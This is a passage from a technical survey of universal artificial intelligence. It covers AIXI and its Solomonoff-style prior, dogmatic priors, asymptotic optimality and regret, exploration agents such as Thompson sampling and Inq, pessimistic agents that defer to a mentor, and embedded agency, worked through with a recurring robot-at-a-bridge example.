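The construction leaves open which environments to include and how to weight them. Hutter's most general choice is to include every environment that a computer program can simulate. (In the technical version, a program need only be able to approximate the environment's probabilities from below.) The weights are

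$$w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)},$$

where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $\nu$. Lengths are relative to a chosen universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. If one environment needs a program ten bits longer than another, it gets about a thousandth of the weight. Hutter justifies this by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer simpler explanations. AIXI is the optimal policy in this mixture. It joins decision theory to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which weights hypotheses by simplicity in the same way.

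Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter used these weights to define intelligence. In words, their proposal in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) is that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. As a formula, the intelligence of a policy is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, V_{\pi,\nu} = V_{\pi,\xi}.$$

The right-hand side is the quantity that AIXI maximises, so AIXI has the highest possible score by definition if it and the measure use the same universal machine. Its score is therefore not independent evidence that it is intelligent.

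With values scaled to between 0 and 1, no agent scores exactly 0 or 1, because the class includes an environment that always gives a reward of 1 and another that always gives a reward of 0. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes that a lookup table can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by storing what AIXI would do in the first $k$ steps. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a table for 44 steps would be within 0.01 of the maximum. It would have about 18 trillion entries even if the environment could respond in only two ways at each step, and nobody knows how to fill them in. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) notes that the measure is computable only asymptotically, which makes it hard to turn into a practical test.

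### What Hutter proved about the mixture

Hutter proved that the optimal policy in any Bayesian mixture is Pareto optimal in the class of environments being mixed, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in one. Because all the weights are positive, such a policy would have a higher weighted average than the optimal policy, which by definition has the highest.

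He also proved a stronger property, balanced Pareto optimality, which means that any rival's weighted gains in some environments are at most its weighted losses in others. At the fork, with weight 0.7 on the stronger bridge and 0.3 on the weaker one, taking the bridge is optimal. Switching to the road gains 2.7 if the bridge is the weaker one, or 0.81 after weighting, and loses 1.8 if it is the stronger one, or 1.26 after weighting. An agent is balanced Pareto optimal exactly when it has the highest weighted average, so this property depends fully on the weights.

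Neither property guarantees that the agent ever does well in the environment it is in. Hutter addresses this with self-optimising policies, whose average reward per step approaches the best possible as the agent's lifespan grows, whichever environment in the class is the true one. He proved that if any such policy exists for a class, the optimal policy in the mixture is also self-optimising.

The proof compares losses. Suppose some rival loses at most $\Delta$ in total, in every environment, by comparison with the best policy there. The rival's weighted average loss is then at most $\Delta$, and that of the policy $\pi^*_\xi$, which is optimal in the mixture, cannot be higher. The true environment contributes $w_\mu$ times its own loss to this average, and no environment contributes a negative amount, so

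$$V_{\pi^*_\mu,\mu} - V_{\pi^*_\xi,\mu} \;\le\; \frac{\Delta}{w_\mu}.$$

If the rival's total loss grows more slowly than the lifespan, the loss per step shrinks to zero for both policies. The factor $1/w_\mu$ does not affect the limit, but with AIXI's weights it is about a billion for an environment whose shortest program has 30 bits.

Hutter's main example is the class of ergodic MDPs, in which some policy keeps returning to every state, so there are no traps. A suitable competing policy acts at random for roughly the first $m^{2/3}$ of its $m$ steps, estimates the transition probabilities, and then follows the policy that is optimal for those estimates. Its loss per step is at most a constant times $m^{-1/3}$, so a lifespan a thousand times longer makes this bound ten times smaller. With discounting, the agent must also look further ahead as it ages. It does so if the weights on successive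 rewards are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, but not if the discount factor is constant. At $\gamma = 0.9$, practically all the weight always falls on the next 44 steps, so exploration that increases reward only after that is never worthwhile.

The result does not extend to AIXI. In the example where one action leads to the maximum reward forever and the other to the minimum, the agent's first choice fixes all its later rewards. No policy can choose correctly both in that environment and in the one with the two actions swapped. Both environments are computable, so the class of all computable environments has no self-optimising policy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) lists self-optimisation among AIXI's properties, but this property holds only for smaller classes that meet Hutter's condition. The same paper reports an earlier conjecture, which turned out to be false, that AIXI would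 come to act optimally in every computable environment.

### The dogmatic prior

Without that guarantee, AIXI can be called optimal only in the weighted average over environments, and the weights depend on the choice of universal machine. This choice matters little for prediction alone, because any universal machine can run another's programs using a translation program of fixed length. For a deterministic computable sequence, changing machines changes the bound on Solomonoff's prediction errors only by a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that there is no similar limit on how much the choice of machine can affect AIXI's behaviour.

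Their construction starts with any policy $\pi$ that a program can carry out, such as walking round a warehouse in a fixed loop. In the version in Leike's thesis, every environment then gets a punishing copy. The copy behaves exactly like the original as long as the agent follows $\pi$, but after the first departure from $\pi$ it pays zero reward forever. With $\xi$ for the ordinary mixture and $\rho$ for the mixture of punishing copies, the dogmatic mixture is

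$$\xi' = (1-\varepsilon)\,\rho + \varepsilon\,\xi,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. Every computable environment still has a positive weight, so this is a legitimate universal prior.

If an agent has followed $\pi$ so far, continuing to follow it has the same value in $\rho$ and in $\xi$, because the copies match the originals. If the agent departs from $\pi$, it gets nothing in $\rho$ and at most 1 in $\xi$, so departing is worth at most $\varepsilon$. AIXI therefore follows $\pi$ as long as the expected average reward from $\pi$ is above $\varepsilon$. For example, if $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\pi$ stays in a loop that gives a reward of 0.1 per step, AIXI does not open a door to a room that gives 1 per step, because opening the door is worth at most 0.01.

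The agent doesn't correct this mistake through experience, because the originals and the copies assign the same probabilities to everything it sees along the loop, so Bayes' rule leaves the balance between them at 99 to 1. The agent could find out which is right only by opening the door, which it never does. In an example from Leike and Hutter, an agent earns a reward for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly. With a suitable dogmatic prior, it predicts only a third of the bits correctly, fewer than it would by tossing a coin.

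The policy must be computable, and its expected future reward must stay above $\varepsilon$. The second condition is weak, because $\varepsilon$ can be arbitrarily small and distant rewards count for little. Leike and Hutter showed that for any computable policy and any margin, some prior keeps AIXI's value within that margin of the policy's value in every environment. The machine that defines such a prior can be close to an ordinary one. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it can run the ordinary machine's programs with only seven extra bits added to each, which divides their weights by 128. The extra bits make little difference to prediction, but here they are enough to stop AIXI from ever trying the door.

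Intelligence scores depend on the choice of universal machine in the same way. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score close to the minimum on the ordinary Legg-Hutter measure. If the measure is based on an unfavourable machine, the ordinary AIXI can score near 0 while other policies score near 1. On some versions of the measure, doing nothing gets close to the highest score of any policy. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence because it depends on which universal machine is chosen.

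### Why every policy becomes Pareto optimal

Leike and Hutter also proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. So although Pareto optimality does not depend on the weights, it cannot distinguish better policies from worse ones in that class.

To prove this, suppose some rival policy dominates a policy $\pi$. The two must act differently after some history. We can then construct an environment that reproduces this history and then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes $\pi$'s next action, and 0 forever if it takes any other. In this environment $\pi$ does better than the rival, so the rival doesn't dominate it. The environment is computable even if $\pi$ is not, since it only has to store one finite history and one action.

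The lay-by at the fork shows the effect on a small scale. With only two possible environments, taking the road dominates stopping at the lay-by. Adding a third environment, in which the road has flooded and the bridge is down, makes stopping there Pareto optimal. For every policy, the class of all computable environments contains one that makes the policy Pareto optimal in the same way. Dominitz and Manski's first step, discarding dominated options, therefore helps only when the decision maker can rule out most environments in advance.

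### Choosing the prior

One response to the dogmatic prior is to restrict the class of environments. Leike and Hutter point out that in the class of ergodic MDPs, a Bayesian agent whose horizon keeps growing ends up acting optimally, whatever its prior. A punishing environment is not ergodic, so this class excludes it. The class also excludes environments with cliffs, ditches or anything else that can permanently damage a robot.

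Another option is to keep the class and allow only "natural" universal machines. One could require short translation programs in both directions between the chosen machine and a standard reference machine. Leike and Hutter object that this moves the problem to the choice of the reference machine. It would also fail to rule out simple dogmas, because the program translating from the ordinary machine to the dogmatic one has to describe the favoured policy, and "always do nothing" takes very few bits to describe. They also mention that Markus Müller tried to find natural machines by looking at how easily machines simulate one another, but this failed because the probability distribution it needed does not exist.

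Sunehag and Hutter use the theory of rational choice to prove that an agent whose choices among bets satisfy a few consistency conditions, such as accepting any bet that is certain to make money, must act as if it had some prior. The conditions don't determine which prior, however, and an agent with a dogmatic one satisfies them. Sunehag and Hutter therefore relax the conditions to allow an agent with several priors, which chooses the policy with the highest value that any of its priors gives. If opening the door has a high enough expected reward under one of the priors, this agent opens it. But the same optimism would send the robot at the fork across the bridge, even if the bridge were the weaker one. Sunehag and Hutter accept that nothing can rule out disaster in fully general environments.

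Genewein, Franklin and colleagues defend optimality under a stated prior in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter. No agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under the universal prior, although AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment. In their view, this makes AIXI the theoretical upper limit of machine intelligence, which real systems can approach. They also consider the objection that an average over all computable worlds is the wrong measure for systems that have to work in ours, and reply that restricting the class of worlds would require strong assumptions.

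The dogmatic prior doesn't refute this position. An agent that is 99 per cent sure that opening the door means zero reward forever is right to keep walking, and its mistake is being so sure. So optimality under a stated prior is a sound standard for making decisions, but it doesn't help in choosing the prior. Genewein and colleagues describe the preference for simplicity as mathematically motivated and not arbitrary, but concede that the choice of universal machine may matter in practice. They suggest collecting as much data as possible from sources of interest and training an approximate universal predictor on it.

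Dominitz and Manski reject the preference for simplicity itself. They know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be true, and they think people differ greatly in what they mean by "simple". But part of the preference is unavoidable. If infinitely many environments share a total weight of 1, only finitely many can have a weight above any given positive level. There are also only finitely many programs of each length, so weights must tend towards zero as programs get longer. This doesn't justify halving the weight for each extra bit or choosing one machine over another, and the dogmatic prior relies on the choice of machine.

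### The mixture as a world model

Given a history and a proposed action, $\xi$ gives probabilities for the next observation and reward, so it is a world model by the definition used so far. Genewein and colleagues use the same term for AIXI's updated mixture. The agent plans as though $\xi$ were the true environment, and $\mu$ affects its plans only through the observations and rewards that update the weights. $\xi$ is a weighted average of the possible environments rather than a guess at which one is $\mu$. In the bridge example, neither possible bridge holds with probability 0.55, but planning with that probability is still the right way to allow for both.

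Leike and Hutter note that this world model becomes accurate about what the agent does. As AIXI continues to act, its estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value. The model need not become accurate about actions the agent avoids. In the warehouse, the dogmatic agent learns to predict the loop very well but still assigns a badly wrong value to the door. A planner has to compare the actions it will take with those it won't, so a world model can predict everything the agent sees and still lead it to the wrong choice. One remedy is to add exploration beyond what the agent would choose using the prior alone.

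A universal agent doesn't have to model the environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) introduces AIQI, an agent that uses a Bayesian mixture over predictors of its return (the reward it will accumulate) instead of over environments. AIQI is to AIXI roughly what Q-learning is to planning with estimated transition probabilities.

No computer can run AIXI exactly. Computing $K(\nu)$ means finding the shortest program for an environment, and no general method can determine which shorter candidates would eventually produce the right output and which would run forever. A computer can approximate $\xi$ from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer, adding the weight of each one that matches the history so far, but it can't compute how much weight is still missing. Choosing actions is also difficult because, if two actions have exactly the same value, better approximations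 may keep changing their order without ever revealing the tie. Leike's thesis shows that accepting any action within a small margin of the best solves this problem. A program can then produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on a good action, although it can't determine when the guesses have settled.

Hutter also designed a version with limits on time and memory, called AIXItl, which runs only programs that come with a proof that they don't overestimate their own value. Leike found a universal machine for which no such proofs exist, so AIXItl has no programs to run when it uses that machine. Practical approximations use far smaller classes of environments. Veness and colleagues built an agent that uses a mixture of predictors based on context trees, which use the most recent part of the history. According to Sunehag and Hutter, the agent's mixture weights can be updated efficiently,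 but it can't plan nearly as far ahead as its objective requires. A discount factor of 0.99999 gives an effective horizon of about 100,000 steps, but in the tasks that Veness and colleagues tested, the agent's search stopped at the end of each episode.

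## Learning the environment while acting in it

A robot that doesn't know whether a bridge will hold can find out by crossing it, but if it falls, it may lose just that trip or all later trips too. Suppose the robot will make 100 trips through the fork. The bridge is again equally likely to be sound or rotten, and its condition never changes. A trip by road is worth 5.4 and a successful crossing is worth 9, with no discounting between trips. A robot that knew the bridge's condition would collect 900 if it was sound and 540 if it was rotten, or 720 on average.

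If someone lifts the robot out of the ditch after a fall, it loses only one trip by testing a rotten bridge. It therefore crosses on its first trip and then keeps to whichever route is better, averaging 717.3. No policy can gain the remaining 2.7, because the robot must either risk a trip to learn about the bridge or do without the knowledge.

If a fall is permanent, crossing on the first trip averages only 450, so the robot should take the road every time for 540. A longer life doesn't make the test worthwhile, since it raises the possible loss in the same proportion as the possible gain. As with a single trip, the robot should cross only if it is more than 60 per cent sure that the bridge is sound. If it is less sure, it should keep to the road, which means it never learns whether the bridge is sound.

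### The value of information

The value of a piece of information is the amount by which it raises expected reward. Suppose the robot has the sensor that is right 80 per cent of the time, and a fall is permanent. After a reading of "sound", the robot should cross the bridge, which gives an expected reward of 720 over the 100 trips. After a reading of "rotten", it should take the road, which gives 540. The average is 630, and without the sensor the robot would take the road for 540, so the reading is worth 90. If someone will lift the robot out after a fall, the reading is worth nothing, because the robot should test the bridge whatever the sensor shows.

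A planner counts this value only if it considers how its beliefs will change, as an agent that plans with a Bayesian mixture does. Such an agent may still stop learning too early for its environment. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with two actions. One always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns probability 1/2 to the second action always giving 0 and 1/4 to it giving 1 from the start.

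With $\gamma = 0.9$ and values scaled so that a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1, never trying the second action is worth 0.5. Trying it once at the start is worth $0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.45 = 0.5875$, so the agent should explore. Suppose it tries the action at step 100 and gets nothing. The chance that the action will ever give a reward has dropped to 1 in 103, and another try is worth less than 0.46, so the agent never tries it again. If the action starts giving rewards at step 200, the agent keeps getting half the reward it could have.

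### Optimality in the long run

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, asked whether any agent ends up acting optimally whichever environment it is in. They defined two versions of this property. Let $h_{<t}$ be the history that the agent has produced before step $t$, and let $V^*_\mu$ be the best value anyone could achieve from there. Values are again scaled to between 0 and 1. A policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment $\mu$ of the class,

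$$V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t}) \to 0.$$

An agent is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over the first $n$ steps goes to zero as $n$ grows. The weak version allows infinitely many bad mistakes, as long as the fraction of time steps they take up goes to zero.

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal for the class of all deterministic computable environments if the discount function is computable. Suppose that in one environment going up always gives a reward of 1/2 and going down gives 0. A strongly asymptotically optimal policy must eventually stop going down for long stretches. But in another computable environment, going down for a long stretch after that point unlocks a reward of 1 forever. The policy never goes down for long enough to unlock this reward, so its value stays at least 1/4 below the optimum.

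They also proved that no computable policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal, under any discounting. For any computable policy, one can write an environment that runs the policy's program and gives a reward of 1 for every action except the one the policy takes.

If the weight on step $k$ is $1/(k(k+1))$, no policy, computable or not, is weakly asymptotically optimal. With these weights, an agent at step $t$ puts half of its remaining weight on steps after $2t$. To rule out rewards that only a long search would find, it would repeatedly have to explore for as many steps as it had already taken, and this exploration would take up a fixed share of its time.

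With a constant discount factor, a weakly asymptotically optimal policy does exist. It goes through a list of all the environments and acts optimally for the first one that fits its history. At each step $t$, it also has a $1/t$ chance of starting a burst of $\log t$ random actions. The bursts eventually outlast any fixed horizon, but their share of the agent's time shrinks to zero. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a burst doesn't cover the effective horizon of 44 steps until about step $10^{19}$.

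### Three ways to explore

In *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012), an optimistic agent starts with a finite list of deterministic environments that includes the true one. Among the environments that fit its history, it picks the one with the highest achievable value and follows the best policy for it. If an observation contradicts the choice, the agent removes that environment from the list and picks again, which can happen only finitely often. If nothing ever contradicts the choice, the agent receives the value it expected, which is at least as high as the optimal value in the true environment.

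The argument also limits the number of errors. The agent's value is more than $\varepsilon$ below the optimum in at most

$$|\mathcal{M}|\,\frac{\log\big(\varepsilon(1-\gamma)\big)}{\gamma - 1}$$

steps, where $|\mathcal{M}|$ is the number of environments. At $\gamma = 0.9$, with $\varepsilon$ set to one per cent of the largest possible value, this is 46 steps for each environment on the list. The list can be very long, since 30 doors that may each be locked or open already make over a billion environments. In their later paper on rationality and optimism, Sunehag and Hutter reduce the problem by building environments from "laws", each of which predicts only part of what happens. Their bound then grows with the number of laws, and two laws for each door make only 60.

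Random environments need a different rule, because a wrong environment may never strictly contradict the history. The 2012 agent drops an environment when the history's probability under it falls below a fraction $z$ of the highest probability under any environment on the list. A small $z$ makes the agent unlikely to drop the true environment by bad luck, but it also keeps wrong environments on the list longer.

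In Thompson sampling, the agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, rather than choosing an optimistic one. It acts optimally for that environment over one effective horizon, then draws again. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) proved in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that the expected gap between the agent's value and the optimal value shrinks to zero. The true environment's weight in the agent's beliefs never vanishes, so the agent keeps drawing it. Any other environment that keeps its weight must predict the results of the agent's actions ever more accurately.

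The same paper shows that Thompson sampling isn't strongly asymptotically optimal. In its counterexample, a detour might become worthwhile after any step, and the agent keeps sampling environments in which it already is. Each useless detour reduces the value by at least 4.5 per cent of the maximum at $\gamma = 0.9$, and the agent makes infinitely many of them, though less and less often.

It can also be wasteful for an agent to explore until it finds the optimum. Leike and colleagues describe a row of levers. The first gives a reward of $1-\varepsilon$, one unknown lever gives 1, and the rest give 0. With 1,000 unknown levers and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, an agent that always pulls the first lever gets 10 less reward over 1,000 steps than one that always pulls the best lever. Thompson sampling loses about 500 while it searches.

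The third agent is Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, which Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) introduced in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*. Inq explores more when it expects to learn more, which it measures by calculating how much an "expedition" of $m$ steps would change its beliefs on average. Crossing the bridge would yield one bit of information if the robot thought both outcomes equally likely, but only 0.08 bits if it were 99 per cent sure of one. Inq considers expeditions of every length. The probability that it takes an expedition's next step is proportional to the expedition's expected information, up to a cap that is lower for longer expeditions.

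If the prior has finite entropy, Inq can gain only a finite amount of information, so its probability of exploring falls to zero. As this happens, its predictions become accurate for every course of action, including those it doesn't take. Its value therefore converges to the optimum with probability 1, which makes it strongly asymptotically optimal. This doesn't contradict the 2011 result, because Inq randomises. An agent that explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ explores less and less often but never stops for good, which no deterministic policy can do.

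All three agents need the true environment to be among those they consider. Their other assumptions differ:

| Agent | Environments | Discounting | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic, deterministic case | Finite list | Constant factor | Optimal from some step on |
| Optimistic, random case | Finite list | Constant factor | Within any chosen margin from some step on, with high probability |
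| Thompson sampling | Any countable class | Any weights with a finite sum | Expected gap goes to zero |
| Inq | All computable environments, including random ones | Horizon must stay bounded | Gap goes to zero with probability 1 |

### Ruined agents that count as optimal

Suppose a bridge is rotten and an agent that falls into the ditch can never leave. All three agents end up there. The optimistic agent crosses at once. Thompson sampling draws the hypothesis that the bridge is sound half the time, so it crosses within ten draws with probability 99.9 per cent. Inq crosses because crossing remains informative until it has tried it. Every action in the ditch gives zero reward, so every action there is optimal, and all three agents still meet their guarantees.

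Lattimore and Hutter raised this objection to their own definitions, which compare the agent only with the best possible performance from its current position. Sunehag and Hutter add that if an agent could destroy itself and did so, all its later behaviour would count as optimal.

Asymptotic optimality exposes agents to the risk of destruction. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2020 that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must try everything, over and over. Suppose it has tried some course of action a hundred times with poor results. In some computable environment, the first hundred tries look the same but the next one leads to maximal reward forever, so the agent has to try again. If each try carries at least a 1 per cent risk of destruction, the agent's chance of surviving 500 tries is below 0.7 per cent, and its chance of surviving endless tries is zero.

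The theorem assumes that the true environment offers no way to get nearly maximal reward forever. It also allows the agent to survive if destruction becomes impossible, for instance because someone has taken away everything the agent could hurt itself with. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated. They consider it reasonable for a Bayesian agent to stop exploring when the risk outweighs the likely gain, even though this gives up asymptotic optimality. Their theorem supports that view for any agent that a mistake can destroy. An asymptotically optimal agent can still do very badly, so asymptotic optimality is better understood as a test of learning than as a goal.

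### Regret, traps and recovery

Regret is a stricter standard because it compares the agent with a policy that was optimal from the first step. After $m$ steps in environment $\mu$, it is

$$R_m(\pi,\mu) = \sup_{\pi'} \mathbb{E}_{\pi',\mu}\left[\sum_{t=1}^m r_t\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\mu}\left[\sum_{t=1}^m r_t\right].$$

Theorists call an environment class learnable if some agent's regret grows more slowly than $m$, so that its regret per step goes to zero. If the robot can never get out of the ditch, no agent can achieve this even at the fork. Staying on the road loses 3.6 per trip if the bridge is sound, and falling in loses 5.4 for each missed trip if it is rotten. However the robot times or randomises its first crossing, its regret is at least 2.16 per trip in one of these two cases, or 216 over 100 trips.

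Leike and colleagues therefore add a condition called recoverability. An environment is recoverable if

$$\sup_\pi \left|\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*_\mu,\mu}\big[V^*_\mu(h_{<t})\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\mu}\big[V^*_\mu(h_{<t})\big] \,\right| \to 0.$$

The formula compares an agent that has always acted optimally with one that has followed the worst possible policy and switches to the optimal one at step $t$. The environment is recoverable if the value lost by switching late shrinks to zero as $t$ grows. In such an environment, any policy whose expected gap from the optimal value goes to zero, including Thompson sampling, has regret that grows more slowly than time. This result requires that the discount weights be positive and never increase, and that the effective horizon grow more slowly than the agent's age.

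A constant discount factor meets the conditions on the weights but makes recoverability very hard to satisfy. Suppose the robot needs ten steps to climb out of the ditch. At $\gamma = 0.9$ those steps carry 65 per cent of the remaining weight, however old the robot is, so the loss never shrinks. Leike and colleagues suggest the weights $e^{-\sqrt{t}}/\sqrt{t}$, which make the agent more far-sighted as it ages. The ten steps then carry about 5 per cent of the remaining weight at step 10,000 and 0.5 per cent at step 1,000,000.

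### Finite guarantees in finite MDPs

The results so far give no date by which the agent will have learned, apart from the optimistic agent's bound on its errors. Finite MDPs allow much more definite statements. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a measure of how long recovery can take. The diameter $D$ is the average number of steps needed to get from one state to another by the fastest policy, for the pair of states where this takes longest:

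$$D = \max_{s \neq s'} \min_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\text{steps from } s \text{ to } s' \text{ under } \pi\big].$$

A ditch that takes ten steps to leave makes the diameter at least 10, and a permanent one makes it infinite.

UCRL2 is an optimistic agent whose world model is a set of MDPs. It counts how often each action in each state led to each next state, and keeps every MDP statistically compatible with those counts. From this set it picks the MDP with the highest achievable average reward and follows a nearly optimal policy for it. It updates the set and the policy once the number of times it has taken some action in some state has doubled since the last update.

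For $S$ states, $A$ actions, rewards between 0 and 1 and no discounting, UCRL2's regret after $T$ steps is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

$$34\, D S \sqrt{A T \log(T/\delta)}.$$

Jaksch and colleagues also proved a lower bound. For any algorithm there is an MDP of the given size and diameter in which its expected regret is at least

$$0.015 \sqrt{D S A T}.$$

This holds if $S$ and $A$ are at least 10, $D$ is at least $20 \log_A S$, and $T$ is at least $DSA$.

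Even with only 20 states, UCRL2's regret bound can be too loose to be useful. With 10 actions, a diameter of 30 and $\delta = 0.01$, the upper bound after a billion steps is about 10 billion. This guarantees nothing, because the agent can't lose more than 1 per step, or 1 billion in total. The bound falls below 1 per step only after about 125 billion steps, and Jaksch and colleagues' formula for a loss of at most 0.1 per step requires 32 trillion. The lower bound at a billion steps is only about 37,000. UCRL2 may learn far faster than its guarantee implies, because the guarantee has to cover the worst MDP of that size.

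The two bounds grow at the same rate with $A$ and, apart from the logarithm, with $T$. In the example, their different dependence on $D$ and $S$ accounts for a factor of about 24, and constants and the logarithm account for the rest of the gap. Later work removed most of the factor of 24. Ignoring logarithms, *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2020) replaced $DS\sqrt{AT}$ with $\sqrt{D\Gamma SAT}$, where $\Gamma$ is the largest number of states that any action can lead to. *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2019) reached $\sqrt{DSAT}$, which matches the lower bound up to constants and logarithms. *Tightening Exploration in Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that its variant, UCRL3, has a burn-in phase ten times shorter than UCRL2's.

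These improvements still require a finite diameter. The diameter can be infinite even without a trap, because some state may be impossible to reach. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) considers a better region that the agent can enter only with a small, possibly zero, probability $\varepsilon$ per attempt. The best average reward is 1 if $\varepsilon$ is positive and 1/2 if it is zero. However many attempts fail, the agent can't rule out a very small positive $\varepsilon$, so an efficient learner must keep trying. Without prior knowledge, its regret can't eventually grow logarithmically, although it can when the diameter is finite.

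### Pessimism and asking for help

If an environment has traps, an agent can be cautious and learn from someone who knows the environment better. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an agent that reverses the optimist's rule. It adds world models to a set, most probable first, until their combined probability exceeds $\beta$, then picks the policy with the highest worst-case value across that set. In the bridge example, with even odds and $\beta = 0.95$, the set contains both models, so the robot takes the road. It would cross the bridge only after three independent sensor readings of "sound", whereas a robot that maximises expected reward would cross after one.

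A purely pessimistic agent would hardly explore, so this one has a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe. At each step the agent samples a model of the world and a model of the mentor from its beliefs. If the mentor seems likely to do much better than the agent's own cautious plan, the agent lets the mentor choose the action. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent's value in the long run at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero. The proof assumes that the true environment and the mentor's policy are among those the agent considers, and that the rewards it actually receives stay above some positive minimum.

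They also proved that the agent is unlikely to cause any event that has never happened before, even if nobody has told it that the event is bad. The proof uses the same device as the dogmatic prior, a copy of the true environment that gives zero reward forever once the event occurs. While this copy is among the models the agent takes seriously, the agent avoids the event or asks the mentor. The probability that it ever causes the event without the mentor is at most $1-\beta$ divided by the copy's prior weight. If that weight is one in a million, guaranteeing a risk of at most 1 per cent requires a $\beta$ of at least 0.99999999.

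This answers the objection about ruined agents, provided the mentor avoids ruin. But the agent may never learn about anything the mentor wouldn't risk trying, and Cohen and Hutter give no limit on how long it depends on the mentor. Their agent can also be computed only with very simple sets of models.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, bound the regret of an agent that acts in environments with traps and asks a mentor for help when its situation is unlike anything it has seen. Both the agent's regret and its number of questions grow more slowly than time, even with infinitely many states and no resets. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) had already stressed that a mentor is not enough unless the agent can decide when to ask.

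The new guarantee assumes that what the agent learns in one state carries over to similar states. It measures regret against the mentor, who may not be optimal. If the mentor always takes the road, a robot that does the same has no regret. Learning can also be slow. If it takes $n$ numbers to describe a state, the bound on regret grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. With ten numbers, a thousand times more experience reduces the bound on regret per step by only about a quarter.

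*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) replaces the mentor with the option to abstain from acting. It proves two impossibility results about when caution is necessary and how much it can achieve, then gives a cautious algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than time if the situations the agent meets come from a fixed distribution. In this model, irreparable harm is an unboundedly large loss from a single action, not a state the agent can't leave.

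## Agents that are part of the environment they model

In all the results so far, the environment can trap the robot but can't damage its program. A robot at the bottom of the ditch keeps calculating its best action even though no action brings any reward. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist for this reason. They compare it to a person playing a video game. The player affects the game only by pressing buttons, and nothing in the game can change the player. A real robot's program runs on a computer that is part of the environment, so water in the ditch can damage the computer running the program.

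In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) list four ways an agent inside its environment differs from the video-game player. The embedded agent has no fixed channel for inputs and outputs, it is smaller than its environment, it can reason about and improve itself, and it is made of the same kind of parts as everything around it.

### Changing programs, missing memory and bad proofs

The usual definition of a policy's value assumes that the agent keeps running that policy. If a robot edits its own code, or a leak corrupts its memory, its later actions come from a different program.

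Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring removed this assumption in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012). In their framework, as *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes it, the environment may produce a new agent at every step, including its program and the hardware it runs on. The value of a sequence of agents is

$$V(\pi_{1:t}) = \sum_{\pi_{t+1}} \rho(\pi_{t+1} \mid \pi_{1:t}) \left[\gamma_{t+1}\, u(\pi_{1:t+1}) + V(\pi_{1:t+1})\right],$$

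where $\pi_t$ is the whole agent at step $t$, $u$ is the utility of the sequence so far, $\gamma_{t+1}$ is a discount weight, and $\rho$ is the probability that the environment turns the agents so far into $\pi_{t+1}$. The formula contains no maximum over actions. The only choice is the initial agent $\pi_1$, and a designer outside the world makes it.

This framework covers any form of self-modification or damage, but it gives little guidance. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* points out that it offers no way to calculate $\rho$, because it assumes nothing about what the agent observes. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. Demski and Garrabrant object that the framework still needs a superintelligent designer who thinks about the world from outside.

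An agent inside the world also can't store a complete model of it. If the robot's memory has $n$ bits, it can be in $2^n$ configurations. A world containing this memory and one other bit has twice as many configurations, so the robot must represent some different worlds identically. A short description of the world might still fit, since a few laws and a starting state can generate a great deal. But Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent could then know the true laws and still be unable to work out most of their consequences. An agent can't update by Bayes' rule until it has calculated the probability of the latest observation under each candidate world.

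Self-knowledge causes a further problem. If an agent is certain that it won't take some action, the expected reward given that action is undefined, because calculating it means dividing by a probability of zero.

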